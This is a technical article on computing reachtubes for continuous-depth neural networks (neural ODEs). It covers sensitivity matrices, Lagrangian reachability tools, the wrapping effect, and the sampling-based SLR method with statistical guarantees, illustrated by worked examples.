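# Stochastic reachtubes with statistical guarantees for continuous-depth neural networks

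## Where a continuous-depth model can go from a ball of starting states

A continuous-depth model is a neural network whose internal state evolves according to a differential equation, whereas an ordinary network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Engineers use these models to analyse time series, control physical systems and classify images. In each case, the starting state may differ slightly from the expected one because a sensor is a little off or someone has tampered with the input. A reachtube encloses, at each of a series of times, every state the model can reach from a ball of such starting states. Some methods compute an enclosure that is mathematically certain to contain these states. Stochastic methods compute the enclosure from randomly sampled trajectories and give it a confidence level, such as 99 percent. Both kinds of method use the same small body of mathematics,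 which mostly concerns how far apart two trajectories can drift.

### The model and its flow

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, arrived at these models from the residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the state: h(t+1) = h(t) + f(h(t), θ(t)), with θ(t) the layer's weights. With more layers and smaller corrections the sequence of states approaches a smooth curve, and the network f then supplies the slope of that curve:

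dx/dt = f(x), with x(0) the starting state.

The model's input is the starting state x(0), and its output is the state x(T) at some later time T. A numerical solver computes x(T) by evaluating f as many times as needed to reach the required accuracy. If f also depends on time, we can add time to the state as an extra coordinate with derivative 1, so the short form covers this case too. Many papers call these models neural ODEs, where ODE stands for "ordinary differential equation".

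Papers on reachtubes regularly use two special forms of the neural ODE as test cases. A continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN) obeys dx/dt = −x/τ + f(x, I), where I is an external input and the leak term −x/τ pulls the state towards zero at a rate set by a fixed time constant τ. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020) introduced the liquid time-constant (LTC) network in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*. It obeys dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)]x + f(x, I)A, where A is a vector of parameters, so its effective time constant changes with the state and the input. Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, rank the LTC network between the CT-RNN and the unrestricted neural ODE in the range of behaviour it can express. In one pair of benchmarks, a network of each type balances a pole on a moving cart. The physics of the cart and the equation of the network together form one larger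 differential equation, which the verifier treats as the model.

The theory requires f to be Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that some number C, the Lipschitz constant, satisfies ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C‖x − y‖ for every pair of states. This ensures that exactly one trajectory passes through each state. The equation must also be forward-complete, meaning that every solution exists for all later times. The equation dx/dt = x² meets neither condition, since the solution from x = 1 is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. A plain network with finite weights and tanh activations meets both, because a single constant C holds over the whole space, which also prevents solutions from becoming infinite in finite time.

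Under these conditions, the state that the model reaches at time t from the starting state x is a function χ(t, x), called the flow. When f is nonlinear, the flow generally has no explicit formula, so one computes its values by running the solver.

### Reachable sets and tubes

Let the initial ball B₀ contain all states within distance δ₀ of a centre x₀. The reachable set at time t is the set of all χ(t, x) with x in B₀. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) notes that nobody can compute this set exactly for a neural ODE, so verification tools compute an overapproximation, which is a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain it. If the overapproximation contains no unsafe state, no trajectory from the ball is in an unsafe state at that time. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because a real trajectory may reach that state or the overapproximation may just be too loose.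 Much of the work on reachtubes therefore aims to make them tighter.

An enclosure is needed even after many solver runs, because each run gives one trajectory and the ball contains infinitely many starting states. *GoTube*, the paper by Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues behind the best-known sampling tool, starts from this problem, noting that solutions calculated for different initial states don't show what happens between them. A single trajectory that enters an unsafe region is enough to prove the model unsafe, so the TNODEV verifier first looks for a counterexample by simulating from the corners, the centre and some random points of its initial set. But even ten thousand safe trajectories can all miss a small set of starting states that leads to an unsafe region. Ruling this out requires a bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories separate.

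A reachtube is a sequence of sets B₁, …, Bₖ, one for each time t₁ < … < tₖ = T, each meant to enclose the reachable set at its time. Sayed and colleagues instead define a "reachable tube" as the union of the reachable sets over every instant from 0 to the final time. A sequence of sets covers only the listed times, so it can miss a state that swings out and back between t₁ and t₂ unless the times are close together and the user has some bound on the model's speed. Many deterministic tools build each set from the one before, which exposes them to the wrapping effect, in which error grows as each step encloses the previous step's enclosure.

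### How far neighbouring trajectories drift apart

The Lipschitz constant C gives a first bound. By Grönwall's inequality, two trajectories that start a distance r apart are at most e^(Ct)·r apart at time t. This bound always holds, but it is often too loose to be useful. With C = 10, the factor at time 1 is about 22,000, so the bound allows a ball of radius 0.1 to spread to a radius of 2,200. The bound is loose because C measures how strongly f varies, but not whether the variation pushes trajectories apart or draws them together. For example, the equation dx/dt = −10x also has Lipschitz constant 10, but its trajectories are about 22,000 times closer at time 1 than at the start. The term −10x is the leak term of a CT-RNN with τ = 0.1.

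A more precise tool is the derivative of the flow with respect to the starting state, F(t, x) = ∂χ(t, x)/∂x. For a model with n state variables, F is an n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column k is the rate at which coordinate i at time t responds to a change in coordinate k at the start. Shifting the starting state by a tiny vector v shifts the state at time t by approximately Fv. F is usually called the sensitivity matrix in reachability work and the deformation gradient in continuum mechanics. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) also uses the second name, because it treats the initial ball as a lump of material that the flow deforms. The stretching factor λ at the starting state x is the norm of F, which is the largest factor by which F lengthens any vector.

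There is no need to know a formula for the flow in order to find F. The flow satisfies ∂χ/∂t = f(χ). Differentiate both sides with respect to the starting state, exchange the order of the two derivatives on the left, and apply the chain rule on the right. The result is the variational equation:

dF/dt = (∂f/∂x) F, with F = I at the start.

Here ∂f/∂x is the matrix of derivatives of the network, evaluated at the current state, and I is the identity matrix. The initial value is I because at time zero the trajectory is still at its starting state, so a shift in the starting state shifts the current state by the same amount. Since ∂f/∂x depends on the current state, the solver advances the state and the matrix being solved for together, in one forward pass over n + n² numbers. For a model with ten variables, that is 110 numbers, compared with ten for simulation alone.

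A linear model in two dimensions shows all of this on a small scale. Take

dx₁/dt = x₁ and dx₂/dt = 0.

The first coordinate changes at a rate equal to its value and the second stays constant, so the flow sends (x₁, x₂) to (eᵗx₁, x₂). The matrix ∂f/∂x has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere at every state, so the variational equation gives a diagonal F with entries eᵗ and 1. At time 1, the flow stretches the first direction by e ≈ 2.718 and leaves the second unchanged. It turns the ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0) into an ellipse centred at (2.718, 0) with half-axes 0.272 and 0.1. The model's Lipschitz constant is 1, so Grönwall's factor at time 1 is also e, which is exact for the first direction and 2.7 times too large for the second.

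In the linear case F is the same for every starting state, so one matrix describes the whole ball. In a nonlinear model F varies with the starting state. For example, the equation dx/dt = x² is unacceptable as a model for all starting states, but it behaves well near zero for a while. After time 1 the flow sends the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 to the interval from −0.091 to 0.111. The stretching factor is exactly 1 at the centre but rises to 1.23 at the right-hand end, so extrapolating from the centre gives a radius of 0.1 and misses the states between 0.1 and 0.111. However, no state ends up farther from the central trajectory than δ₀ times the largest stretching factor anywhere in the ball, here 0.123. This is because the straight segment from x₀ to any starting state x stays inside the ball, and adding up the stretching along it bounds the final distance. A sensitivity matrix at a sampled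 point is therefore useful only together with some control over how much F changes between samples, and the methods for computing reachtubes differ largely in how they get that control.

### Reducing the tube to a radius

Suppose each set in the tube is itself a ball, centred on the state that the central trajectory has reached. One run of the solver supplies all the centres. What remains at each time tⱼ is a single number, the radius δⱼ, and the requirement on it is

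δⱼ ≥ m* = max over x in B₀ of ‖χ(tⱼ, x) − χ(tⱼ, x₀)‖.

At a given time, the true maximum m* is the largest distance from the central trajectory over all trajectories that start in the initial ball. It is therefore the smallest radius at which a ball centred on that trajectory encloses the reachable set. In the linear example, m* is 0.272 at time 1. The disc of that radius has 2.7 times the area of the ellipse inside it, so even the smallest enclosing ball includes unreachable states when the flow stretches some directions more than others. Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues reduce this excess by measuring distance in a metric fitted to the central trajectory, which turns the enclosing balls into ellipsoids. They still have to find one maximum per time point.

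This maximum occurs on the surface of the ball, so only the surface has to be searched. Trajectories of a differential equation cannot cross, so two different starting states never end at the same place. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (Dupont, Doucet and Teh, 2019) uses this property to show that neural ODEs cannot represent some functions. Running the equation backwards from a reached state recovers the starting state, which depends continuously on the reached state. The flow at any fixed time is therefore a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse. Such a map carries the boundary of a closed, bounded set onto the boundary of its image and the interior onto the interior. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023) states this standard fact in the form needed here.

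The reachable state y farthest from the centre of the enclosing ball lies on the boundary of the reachable set. If y were in the interior, a small ball around it would also belong to the reachable set, and some state in that ball would be farther from the centre than y. Since y is on the boundary, its starting state lies on the surface of B₀.

An ordinary layered network lacks this property because it can fold its input space. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function sin(πx) sends the centre and both ends to 0 and the point ½ to 1, so checking only the ends would give a largest distance from the centre's image of 0 instead of 1. Dupont and colleagues point out that residual networks can also make trajectories jump across each other, because their steps are finite. The surface argument therefore applies to the exact flow, and a solver with very coarse steps could violate it. With that caveat,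 the reduction is widely used, including by tools that do no sampling. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, use it to propagate the boundary of the initial set in a deterministic method.

In the linear example the surface is a circle, and the starting state at angle φ is (1 + 0.1 cos φ, 0.1 sin φ). At time 1, the trajectory from that state is 0.1·√(e² cos² φ + sin² φ) away from the central trajectory. This distance is largest, 0.272, at 0 and 180 degrees and smallest, 0.1, at 90 and 270. Trajectories simulated from 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees all end at a distance of 0.205, a quarter below the maximum. A tube of radius 0.205 would contain all four but miss both tips of the ellipse. With n state variables there are n − 1 angles to search, and for a nonlinear model the distance can have many local maxima on the surface.

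### What is random in a stochastic reachtube

The model is deterministic. It has no noise term, so two exact runs from the same starting state give the same trajectory. Chance enters when the verifier draws starting states at random from the surface of the initial ball, because an unlucky draw can miss the region where the distance peaks. The first method to compute reachtubes for neural ODEs in this way was named Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability. Its successor, *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2021), used the term "stochastic verification" in its title, and the later conference version changed "stochastic" to "statistical".

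The word "stochastic" can wrongly suggest that the system itself is random. *TubeDAgger* (2025), which uses GoTube to bound the states that an expert controller visits, describes stochastic reach-tube methods as including probabilistic models of noise and propagating distributions of inputs. Other stochastic reachability methods do handle random parameters or random jumps, but GoTube does not. Its developers list neural stochastic differential equations, whose dynamics contain noise, among the systems it cannot yet verify. For a fixed model, ball and time, the true maximum m* is a fixed number, and only the verifier's estimate of it varies between runs.

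## Computing a certain tube with Lagrangian reachability

The reachable set always fits inside a ball whose radius is δ₀ times the largest stretching factor in the initial ball. Lagrangian reachability computes a number Λ that is guaranteed to be at least as large as the stretching factor λ at every starting state, and uses Λδ₀ as the radius. The name comes from continuum mechanics, where a Lagrangian description follows each particle from its starting position. *Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for nonlinear differential equations in general, with a tool called LRT. Later versions also covered the times between grid points, and one in 2020 included the first tests on neural ODEs.

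### Arithmetic with guaranteed bounds

Each starting state has its own sensitivity matrix, so the algorithm has to compute with whole sets of numbers. Interval arithmetic does this by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. The sum of [1, 2] and [3, 5] is [4, 7], which contains every sum of a number from the first interval and a number from the second. Since a computer keeps only finitely many digits, the software also rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is called outward rounding. Kapela, Mrozek and colleagues (2020), in *CAPD::DynSys*, describe the library that LRT used for this and evaluate sin²(x)eˣ + 2x cos x at x = 0.75 as an example. Ordinary arithmetic returns 2.0811579830642382, with the last digit slightly off, while interval arithmetic returns two bounds about 10⁻¹⁴ apart with the true value between them.

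The bounds are safe but can be much too wide. If x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for x − x, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Much of the work in this field goes into arranging computations to keep this excess width small.

A validated solver applies interval arithmetic to a differential equation. An ordinary solver returns an approximation with an error estimate that may be wrong. When a validated solver returns a result, as Nedialkov, Jackson and Corliss explain in *Validated solutions of initial value problems for ordinary differential equations*, exactly one solution exists and the result encloses it. Each step has two phases. The solver first looks for a coarse box that no trajectory can leave during the step. If X is the box of current states and h the length of the step, a candidate box Y passes the test when

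X + [0, h]·f(Y) ⊆ Y.

The left side contains every point a trajectory could reach by moving for at most time h at velocities found in Y. If all those points are in Y, the trajectories stay in Y. In the second phase, the solver takes a more accurate numerical step and adds a bound on the formula's error, evaluated over the coarse box. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot give such error bounds for the whole Runge-Kutta family in *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods*.

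The equation dx/dt = x² with starting states from −0.1 to 0.1 can be worked by hand. We take a single step of length 1 and try Y = [−0.1, 0.12]. The velocities in Y lie between 0 and 0.0144, so the left side of the test is [−0.1, 0.1144], and Y passes. The variational equation is dF/dt = 2xF. Since x stays in Y, the growth rate 2x stays between −0.2 and 0.24, so at time 1 the sensitivity F lies between e^(−0.2) = 0.819 and e^(0.24) = 1.271 for every starting state. With Λ = 1.271, the radius is 0.127. The true maximum m* is 0.111, so the tube is about 14 percent too wide, but it is certain and required no sampled trajectories. Even a perfect bound on F would give a radius of 0.123, because the method applies the largest stretching factor to the entire distance from the centre.

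### One step of LRT

With more than one state variable, F is a matrix, and LRT encloses it in an interval matrix, a matrix whose entries are intervals. The tool divides the time horizon into equal steps and does the following in each:

1. Integrate the centre of the current ball with the validated solver. The result is a small box that contains the central trajectory's next state.
2. Choose the metric in which to measure the next ball.
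3. Put the current ball inside a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, which is the form of input that LRT passes to CAPD.
4. Integrate the equation and its variational equation over that whole box. The result is an interval matrix that contains the sensitivity matrix of every state in the ball.
5. Compute an upper bound Λ on the norm of every matrix in the interval matrix, and multiply the radius by Λ.

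The new ball is the starting set for the next step, so after k steps the radius is δ₀ times the product of the k values of Λ.

For the fifth step, LRT uses the fact that the norm of F is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of FᵀF, known in continuum mechanics as the right Cauchy-Green tensor. Finding the exact maximum norm over an interval matrix is hard, but an upper bound is enough. Suppose the diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix lie in [1.9, 2.1] and [0.4, 0.6] and both off-diagonal entries lie in [−0.1, 0.1]. The matrix of midpoints has norm 2 and the matrix of half-widths has norm 0.2, so no matrix in the set has a norm above their sum, 2.2. The exact maximum is 2.107. Later versions of the tool run several bounding algorithms and keep the smallest bound, which is safe because all the bounds are valid.

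Cyranka and colleagues prove that the enlarged ball encloses the reachable set whenever the interval matrix contains every sensitivity matrix from the ball and Λ bounds all their norms. Their proof wrongly assumes that the difference between two final states equals F(ξ) times the difference between the starting states, for a single point ξ on the segment between them. This holds for functions with one output but can fail for functions with several, since each output may need a different ξ. The theorem still holds, because integrating F along the segment gives the required inequality without a single ξ. The 2020 paper on LRT's successor uses that inequality instead.

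### Measuring distance in a fitted metric

Multiplying the norms of successive steps can greatly overestimate how much the radius grows. *Tight Continuous-Time Reachtubes for Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a sensitivity matrix F with rows (1, 1) and (−4, 1), whose norm is 4.19. If every step had this matrix, multiplying the norms over ten steps would enlarge the radius by a factor of 4.19¹⁰, or about 1.7 million. Ten applications of F actually lengthen a vector by a factor of at most about 6,240. The product of norms is too large because the longest vectors after one step do not point in the direction that F stretches most in the next.

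Measuring length differently recovers most of the loss. An invertible matrix A defines a metric in which the length of v is the ordinary length of Av. The papers usually write this length as √(vᵀMv), with M = AᵀA. A ball in such a metric is an ellipsoid in ordinary coordinates. The example can use the length √(4v₁² + v₂²), which counts the first coordinate double. In this metric F rotates every vector and lengthens it by exactly √5 ≈ 2.24. Ten steps give a factor of 3,125, and converting the initial ball from the ordinary metric adds another factor of at most 2, for a total of 6,250, which is almost exactly right.

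When the metric changes from A₀ to A₁ during a step, the stretching factor becomes the norm of A₁FA₀⁻¹, because A₀ measures lengths before the step and A₁ measures them after it. The enclosure theorem holds for every choice of the two matrices, so a poor metric can only make the tube looser. A tool can therefore choose the metric using heuristics and ordinary floating-point arithmetic, as long as it bounds the resulting norm rigorously.

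In 2017, LRT computed the metric with a formula in two dimensions and with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation, in higher ones. The optimisation was slow and sometimes numerically unstable. The 2018 paper replaced it with a formula that takes A to be the inverse of the matrix of F's eigenvectors. It proves that no other metric gives a smaller stretching factor for the same F, provided that the same metric applies before and after the step. The matrix AFA⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as F whatever A is, and a matrix's norm is never smaller than the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. In the eigenvector metric the norm equals that value, which is √5 in the example, where the eigenvalues are 1 ± 2i.

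When Cyranka and colleagues ran LRT with only the Euclidean metric, its tubes blew up on three of eight benchmark systems, but LRT completed all eight when the metric could change. However, on a forced oscillator, switching metrics widened the tube sharply in the first steps, when the new coordinates differed a lot from the old ones, before the tube shrank in the long run. The 2018 version therefore switches only if the old metric's stretching factor exceeds the new one's by a set ratio.

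### Covering the times between grid points

The balls computed so far enclose the states at the grid times. The 2017 tool could cover the gaps with the solver's coarse boxes, but these are loose. Cyranka and colleagues built a continuous-time version, CLRT, that enlarges the ball at the start of each step until it holds for the whole step. If the ball has radius δ, they look for a larger radius Δ such that

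δ + h · (the greatest speed anywhere in the ball of radius Δ) ≤ Δ.

Their theorem guarantees that every trajectory from the smaller ball then stays in the larger one for the whole step. As with the coarse box, this holds because a state that starts within δ of the centre and moves no faster than that speed for time h cannot get more than Δ from the centre.

In the linear model dx₁/dt = x₁, dx₂/dt = 0, the greatest speed in a ball of radius Δ around (1, 0) is 1 + Δ. If the set starts as the ball of radius 0.1 around that point, the smallest Δ that satisfies the condition is 0.222 with steps of length 0.1 and 0.111 with steps of length 0.01. Shorter steps therefore give a thinner tube but more pieces to compute. CLRT halves the step until the sensitivity matrix over it is close to the identity matrix, which means the set hardly deforms before the next grid time.

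For a nonlinear model, finding the greatest speed is an optimisation problem that may have many local maxima, and an ordinary optimiser can miss the highest. CLRT therefore uses the optimiser's answer only as a first guess. It then uses dReal, a solver for logical formulas over the real numbers, to check whether any state in the larger ball moves faster than the guess. If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", this proves that none does. Otherwise, CLRT raises the guess and checks again.

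### How boxes make errors grow

The wrapping effect is easy to see in the system dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁, which rotates every state around the origin and preserves all distances. Suppose the initial set is an upright square centered at the origin with half-side 1. After an eighth of a turn, the reachable set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has half-side √2. If each step starts from the previous step's box, the half-side grows by a factor of √2 every time. After eight steps, the true set is back where it began, but the box has half-side 16 and 256 times the area.

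Shorter steps make this worse. Rotating the box by an angle θ and enclosing it in a new axis-aligned box multiplies the half-side by cos θ + sin θ. Over a full turn, the half-side grows by a factor of 199 with 36 steps and 480 with 360 steps. As the steps shrink, the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535. All of this growth comes from the repeated boxing, not from the model or rounding.

The standard remedy, due to Rudolf Lohner, is to store the set in coordinates that turn with it. The solver represents the set as a point plus Q times a box, where Q is a matrix with perpendicular columns. It updates Q at every step so that the columns follow the longest edges of the set. In the rotation example, Q turns with the square and the box inside keeps its size, apart from rounding. CAPD uses such representations. Kapela and colleagues note that curved shapes, such as those bounded by polynomials,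 enclose the set more accurately, but the computation they require grows rapidly with dimension.

LRT's balls handle pure rotation without loss, because a rotation's stretching factor is 1. Wrapping arises because LRT has to put each ball or ellipsoid in an upright box before it can enclose the sensitivity matrix. In one metric from the 2017 experiments, the smallest upright box around the ellipse has 2.2 times the ellipse's area, while a box aligned with the ellipse's own axes has 1.3 times. The excess grows quickly with dimension, and in twelve dimensions the box around a ball has about 3,000 times the ball's volume.

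The extra states in the box do no harm in a linear model, because its sensitivity matrix is the same everywhere. In a nonlinear model, the interval matrix has to cover the sensitivity at all of these states, including ones that no trajectory visits. This widens the matrix and raises Λ, which makes the next ball and its box larger. Multiplying interval matrices to form FᵀF loses more precision, especially when the intervals are wide. Cyranka and colleagues found that for large initial balls, these losses could make LRT's tube looser than the tube that CAPD or Flow*, another validated tool, produced on its own. LRT also carries the centre from step to step as a box, which wraps in the same way as the square.

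Some methods provide certainty without suffering from wrapping. In a comparison of fifteen methods, Gruenbacher and colleagues list LRT, CAPD and Flow* as deterministic and subject to wrapping, but they also list several deterministic methods that are free of it. These combine simulations with bounds on sensitivity or contraction.

### What LRT-NG changed

The next tool, LRT-NG, was meant to reduce these losses. In *Under the Hood of a Stand-Alone Lagrangian Reachability Tool*, Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2019) first replaced CAPD with their own integrator, which combined simple low-order formulas with Lohner's method. The new integrator reproduced the earlier tight tubes on three benchmarks, but the tubes for the other models blew up. In *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020) then presented LRT-NG with a new metric, a new way of combining enclosures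 and a new treatment of the centre.

The 2020 paper calls the eigenvector metric "a correct result for the wrong optimization problem". That metric minimises the stretching factor, but what matters for verification is the size of the ellipsoid in ordinary coordinates. The linear model with dx₁/dt = x₁ shows the difference. The eigenvectors of its sensitivity matrix are the coordinate axes, so the eigenvector metric is the ordinary one, and the enclosure at time 1 is still a disc around a much thinner ellipse. LRT-NG instead sets

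Aᵢ = A₀Fᵢ⁻¹,

where Fᵢ is the sensitivity matrix of the central trajectory from the start to time tᵢ. The unit ball of this metric is the image of the initial metric's unit ball under Fᵢ. In the example, the enclosure is the exact ellipse.

This choice rests on a theorem that no other metric gives an ellipsoid of smaller volume for the matrix Fᵢ. A linear map multiplies volume by the absolute value of its determinant, so the image of the initial ball has |det Fᵢ| times the ball's volume, and any ellipsoid enclosing the image has at least that volume. Gruenbacher and colleagues derive the same lower bound from the inequality between a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the geometric mean of its eigenvalues. With Aᵢ = A₀Fᵢ⁻¹, the stretching factor is exactly 1 and the ellipsoid attains the bound. The optimality holds only for the central sensitivity matrix. In a nonlinear model, Λ rises above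 1 because F varies across the ball and the interval matrix overestimates that variation, so another metric might do slightly better.

LRT-NG also measures stretching directly from the initial ball to time tᵢ, so it no longer multiplies one norm per step. It still multiplies interval matrices to obtain the sensitivity over the whole period, and uses Lohner's method to limit the wrapping effect in that product.

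Intersecting two enclosures makes up for a weakness of the new metric. Suppose the central sensitivity matrix is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25, and that across the ball the first entry ranges from 3.6 to 4.4 and the second from 0.15 to 0.35, which are variations of 10 and 40 percent relative to the centre. The larger variation sets the stretching factor in the fitted metric at 1.4, and this enlarges the ellipse in both directions, to half-axes of 5.6δ₀ and 0.35δ₀. In the ordinary metric the stretching factor is 4.4, which gives a disc of radius 4.4δ₀ that is not as long as the ellipse but far too tall. The supporting lemma follows because the enclosure theorem holds in each metric separately, so the reachable set lies in both enclosures and therefore in their intersection, which reaches only 4.4δ₀ along one axis and 0.35δ₀ along the other. This smaller set fits in a smaller box, which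 makes the interval matrix for the next step tighter.

The centre no longer travels as a box. After each step LRT-NG restarts from the midpoint of the solver's box and adds the possible error to the ball's radius. If εᵢ is the new error in step i and Λᵢ bounds the stretching in a small region around the centre during that step, the accumulated error is

σᵢ = Λᵢσᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ,

and the radius is the stretching factor times δ₀, plus σᵢ. The triangle inequality guarantees that the resulting ball encloses the reachable set. In the rotation model, suppose that each of 360 steps adds an error of ε to each coordinate. Carrying the centre as an upright box turns this into an error of about 27,700ε per coordinate after one turn. Adding the errors to the radius gives about 510ε.

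### What the certainty rests on

The 2017 correctness theorem assumes that the validated solver's interval matrices contain every sensitivity matrix, that the solver has proved that solutions exist throughout each step, and that the algorithm finishes. The first two assumptions depend on the error bounds of the integration formula and on outward rounding in every operation that affects the enclosure. Other parts of the program can be approximate. For example, the 2019 tool estimates the sensitivity matrix without an error bound when it picks the length of a step, because a bad choice there can only make the enclosure looser.

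The code must also implement the mathematics correctly. Cyranka and colleagues relied on CAPD partly because mathematicians had already used it in peer-reviewed computer-assisted proofs, and they left a rival prototype out of their comparison because nobody had certified that its results were conservative. Nedialkov wrote the validated solver VNODE-LP entirely as a literate program, which combines code and explanation in one document so that a reader can check it line by line. LRT-NG replaced CAPD with its own integrator, so its tubes depend on newer code with a shorter record of use.

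Even a perfect tool's guarantee covers only the exact solutions of the equation it receives. A deployed neural ODE runs on an ordinary numerical solver, whose output differs from the exact solution by some error. A user who needs certainty about the running software has to add a bound on that error to the tube's radius.

A correct tool of this kind fails by producing a tube too wide to be useful, or no tube at all. LRT-NG could compute a tube for a cart-pole system with an LTC controller only until time 0.57, although Flow* and CAPD failed sooner. Gruenbacher and colleagues concluded that conservative methods still work poorly over long horizons on high-dimensional, stiff systems, in which some variables change much faster than others, and proposed stochastic methods as a complement.

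## Finding the radius by random search with guaranteed Lipschitz bounds

Lagrangian reachability computes a radius from a bound on the stretching everywhere in the initial ball, without searching for the trajectory that ends farthest from the centre. Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR), which Gruenbacher and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, searches for that trajectory directly. At each time tⱼ, it searches the surface of the initial ball for the true maximum m* of d(x), the distance between the trajectory from x and the central trajectory. Simulation gives d(x) at any single point, and interval arithmetic then shows how far around that point the result extends.

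### The search at one time point

The user chooses a tightness factor μ, such as 1.1, and an error probability γ, such as 0.01. SLR then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a starting state at random from the surface and simulate its trajectory.
2. If the state lies outside every cap drawn so far, climb by gradient steps to a nearby local maximum of d. Keep both ends of the climb as visited points.
3. Draw a cap around each visited point, inside which d is certain not to exceed μm̄. Here m̄, the sample maximum, is the largest distance found so far.
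4. Compute the probability that at least one cap contains the maximiser x*, the starting state whose trajectory ends at distance m*. Stop once this probability reaches 1 − γ and return μm̄ as the radius.

If at least one cap contains x*, the radius is large enough, even if we don't know which cap it is, because d(x*) = m* and d never exceeds μm̄ inside a cap.

When the search finds a larger m̄, all the caps grow and SLR recomputes them. Otherwise, SLR computes only the new point's cap. Gruenbacher and colleagues adapted the scheme from tabu search, an optimisation method that excludes regions already explored.

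The samples must be uniform by area. In three or more dimensions, drawing a point's angles uniformly would crowd the samples around the poles. Only the random points count towards the probability in step 4, because the points where the climbs end are not random. The published pseudocode mistakenly returns m̄ as the radius instead of μm̄, which the paper's text correctly uses. A tube of radius m̄ is too small unless the search has found the exact maximum.

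### Climbing with a single forward pass

A point on the surface of an n-dimensional ball has n − 1 angles, which we collect in a vector φ. With y for the state that the trajectory reaches at time tⱼ, the chain rule gives the gradient that each climb follows:

∂d/∂φ = (∂d/∂y) · F · (∂x/∂φ).

In the Euclidean metric, ∂d/∂y is the unit vector that points from the central trajectory to y. The sensitivity matrix F solves the variational equation, and ∂x/∂φ consists of sines and cosines.

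In the earlier linear model dx₁/dt = x₁, dx₂/dt = 0, with the ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0), the trajectory from 45 degrees ends 0.205 from the centre at time 1, and the formula gives a gradient of −0.156 per radian. Reducing the angle therefore increases the distance, and the climb ends at 0 degrees with the true maximum of 0.272. The gradient is zero at 90 degrees, where the distance is smallest. SLR ends a climb when a step barely changes the distance, so a climb that starts close to 90 degrees may stop at once.

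The guarantee still holds if a climb stops early. Every visited point belongs to a real trajectory, so m̄ never exceeds m*, and a low m̄ only makes the caps smaller and the search longer.

Training software for neural ODEs usually computes gradients with the adjoint method, which runs the model forwards and then solves a second equation backwards in time. SLR computes F in the forward pass and needs no backward pass. Gruenbacher and colleagues therefore put the saving at 50 percent, but that figure counts passes and ignores their size. With 16 state variables, SLR integrates 272 variables in its single pass, while the adjoint method integrates 16 forwards and 32 backwards if the user wants only the gradient with respect to the starting state. For larger models, the single pass may well be slower.

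### How large a cap can be

Suppose λ is an upper bound on the stretching factor throughout a region around a visited point x. For any other starting state y in that region,

|d(y) − d(x)| ≤ ‖χ(tⱼ, y) − χ(tⱼ, x)‖ ≤ λ‖y − x‖.

The first inequality is the triangle inequality, and the second adds up the stretching along the straight segment from x to y. Starting from d(x), the distance can therefore rise by at most λr within a radius r. It stays at or below μm̄ if λr is no more than the gap μm̄ − d(x), so the largest radius that this argument allows is

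r = (μm̄ − d(x))/λ.

In the linear model, λ is e ≈ 2.718. If SLR has visited only the point at 45 degrees, m̄ is 0.205 and the cap around that point has a radius of 0.0075. Once the climb raises m̄ to 0.272, the radius of that cap grows to 0.035, more than four times as large. A cap around the point at 90 degrees would have a radius of 0.073, while the cap at the maximiser has a radius of 0.01. Caps are smallest where the distance is largest, which is also where coverage matters most.

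The segment from x to y passes through the inside of the ball, but the paper's theorem, read literally, requires λ to hold only on a region that contains the curved cap. This leaves a gap in the proof. The interval computation closes the gap because it starts from a box around the cap, and a box that contains two points also contains the segment between them.

SLR computes λ for a region by interval integration, as Gruenbacher and colleagues do in LRT-NG. Because r depends on λ, and λ must hold on a region of radius at least r, SLR computes the two iteratively. It starts with λ for the whole initial ball and computes r. It then reduces the region's radius s to halfway between its current value and r, recomputes λ and r, and repeats until s is only slightly larger than r. If r exceeds s, SLR enlarges the region and tries again, so the final λ always holds on the whole final cap.

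The model dx₁/dt = x₁², dx₂/dt = 0 illustrates the gain. Suppose the search over the ball of radius 0.1 around the origin has already found the true maximum distance at time 1, which is 0.111. With μ = 1.1, no distance inside a cap may exceed 0.122. The trajectory from (0, 0.1) ends at distance 0.1, which is 0.022 below that limit. The bound for the whole ball is λ = 1.235, so the first radius is r = 0.0180. The next region has radius 0.059, where λ is 1.129 and r rises to 0.0197. With further repetition, r converges to 0.0213, which is 18 percent larger than the first radius. In 16 dimensions, the same increase in radius would make a small cap's area about 12 times as large.

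However, each repetition requires another interval integration. Gruenbacher and colleagues expect that for some models it will be faster to compute λ once for the whole ball and accept smaller caps.

### Starting again from the initial ball

At every time point, SLR discards its caps and searches the original starting states again. The radius at tⱼ does not depend on the previous radius, so an overestimate at one time does not affect the next. In a model that only rotates states around the centre, every distance stays at δ₀, and with μ = 1.1 the radius is 1.1δ₀ after any number of turns. If the method instead enclosed each ball in the next and enlarged the radius by 10 percent every time, the radius would be about 13,800δ₀ after 100 time points. *TubeDAgger* attributes the stability of stochastic reachtubes over long horizons to this independence between time steps, which also lets a computer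 process all the time points in parallel.

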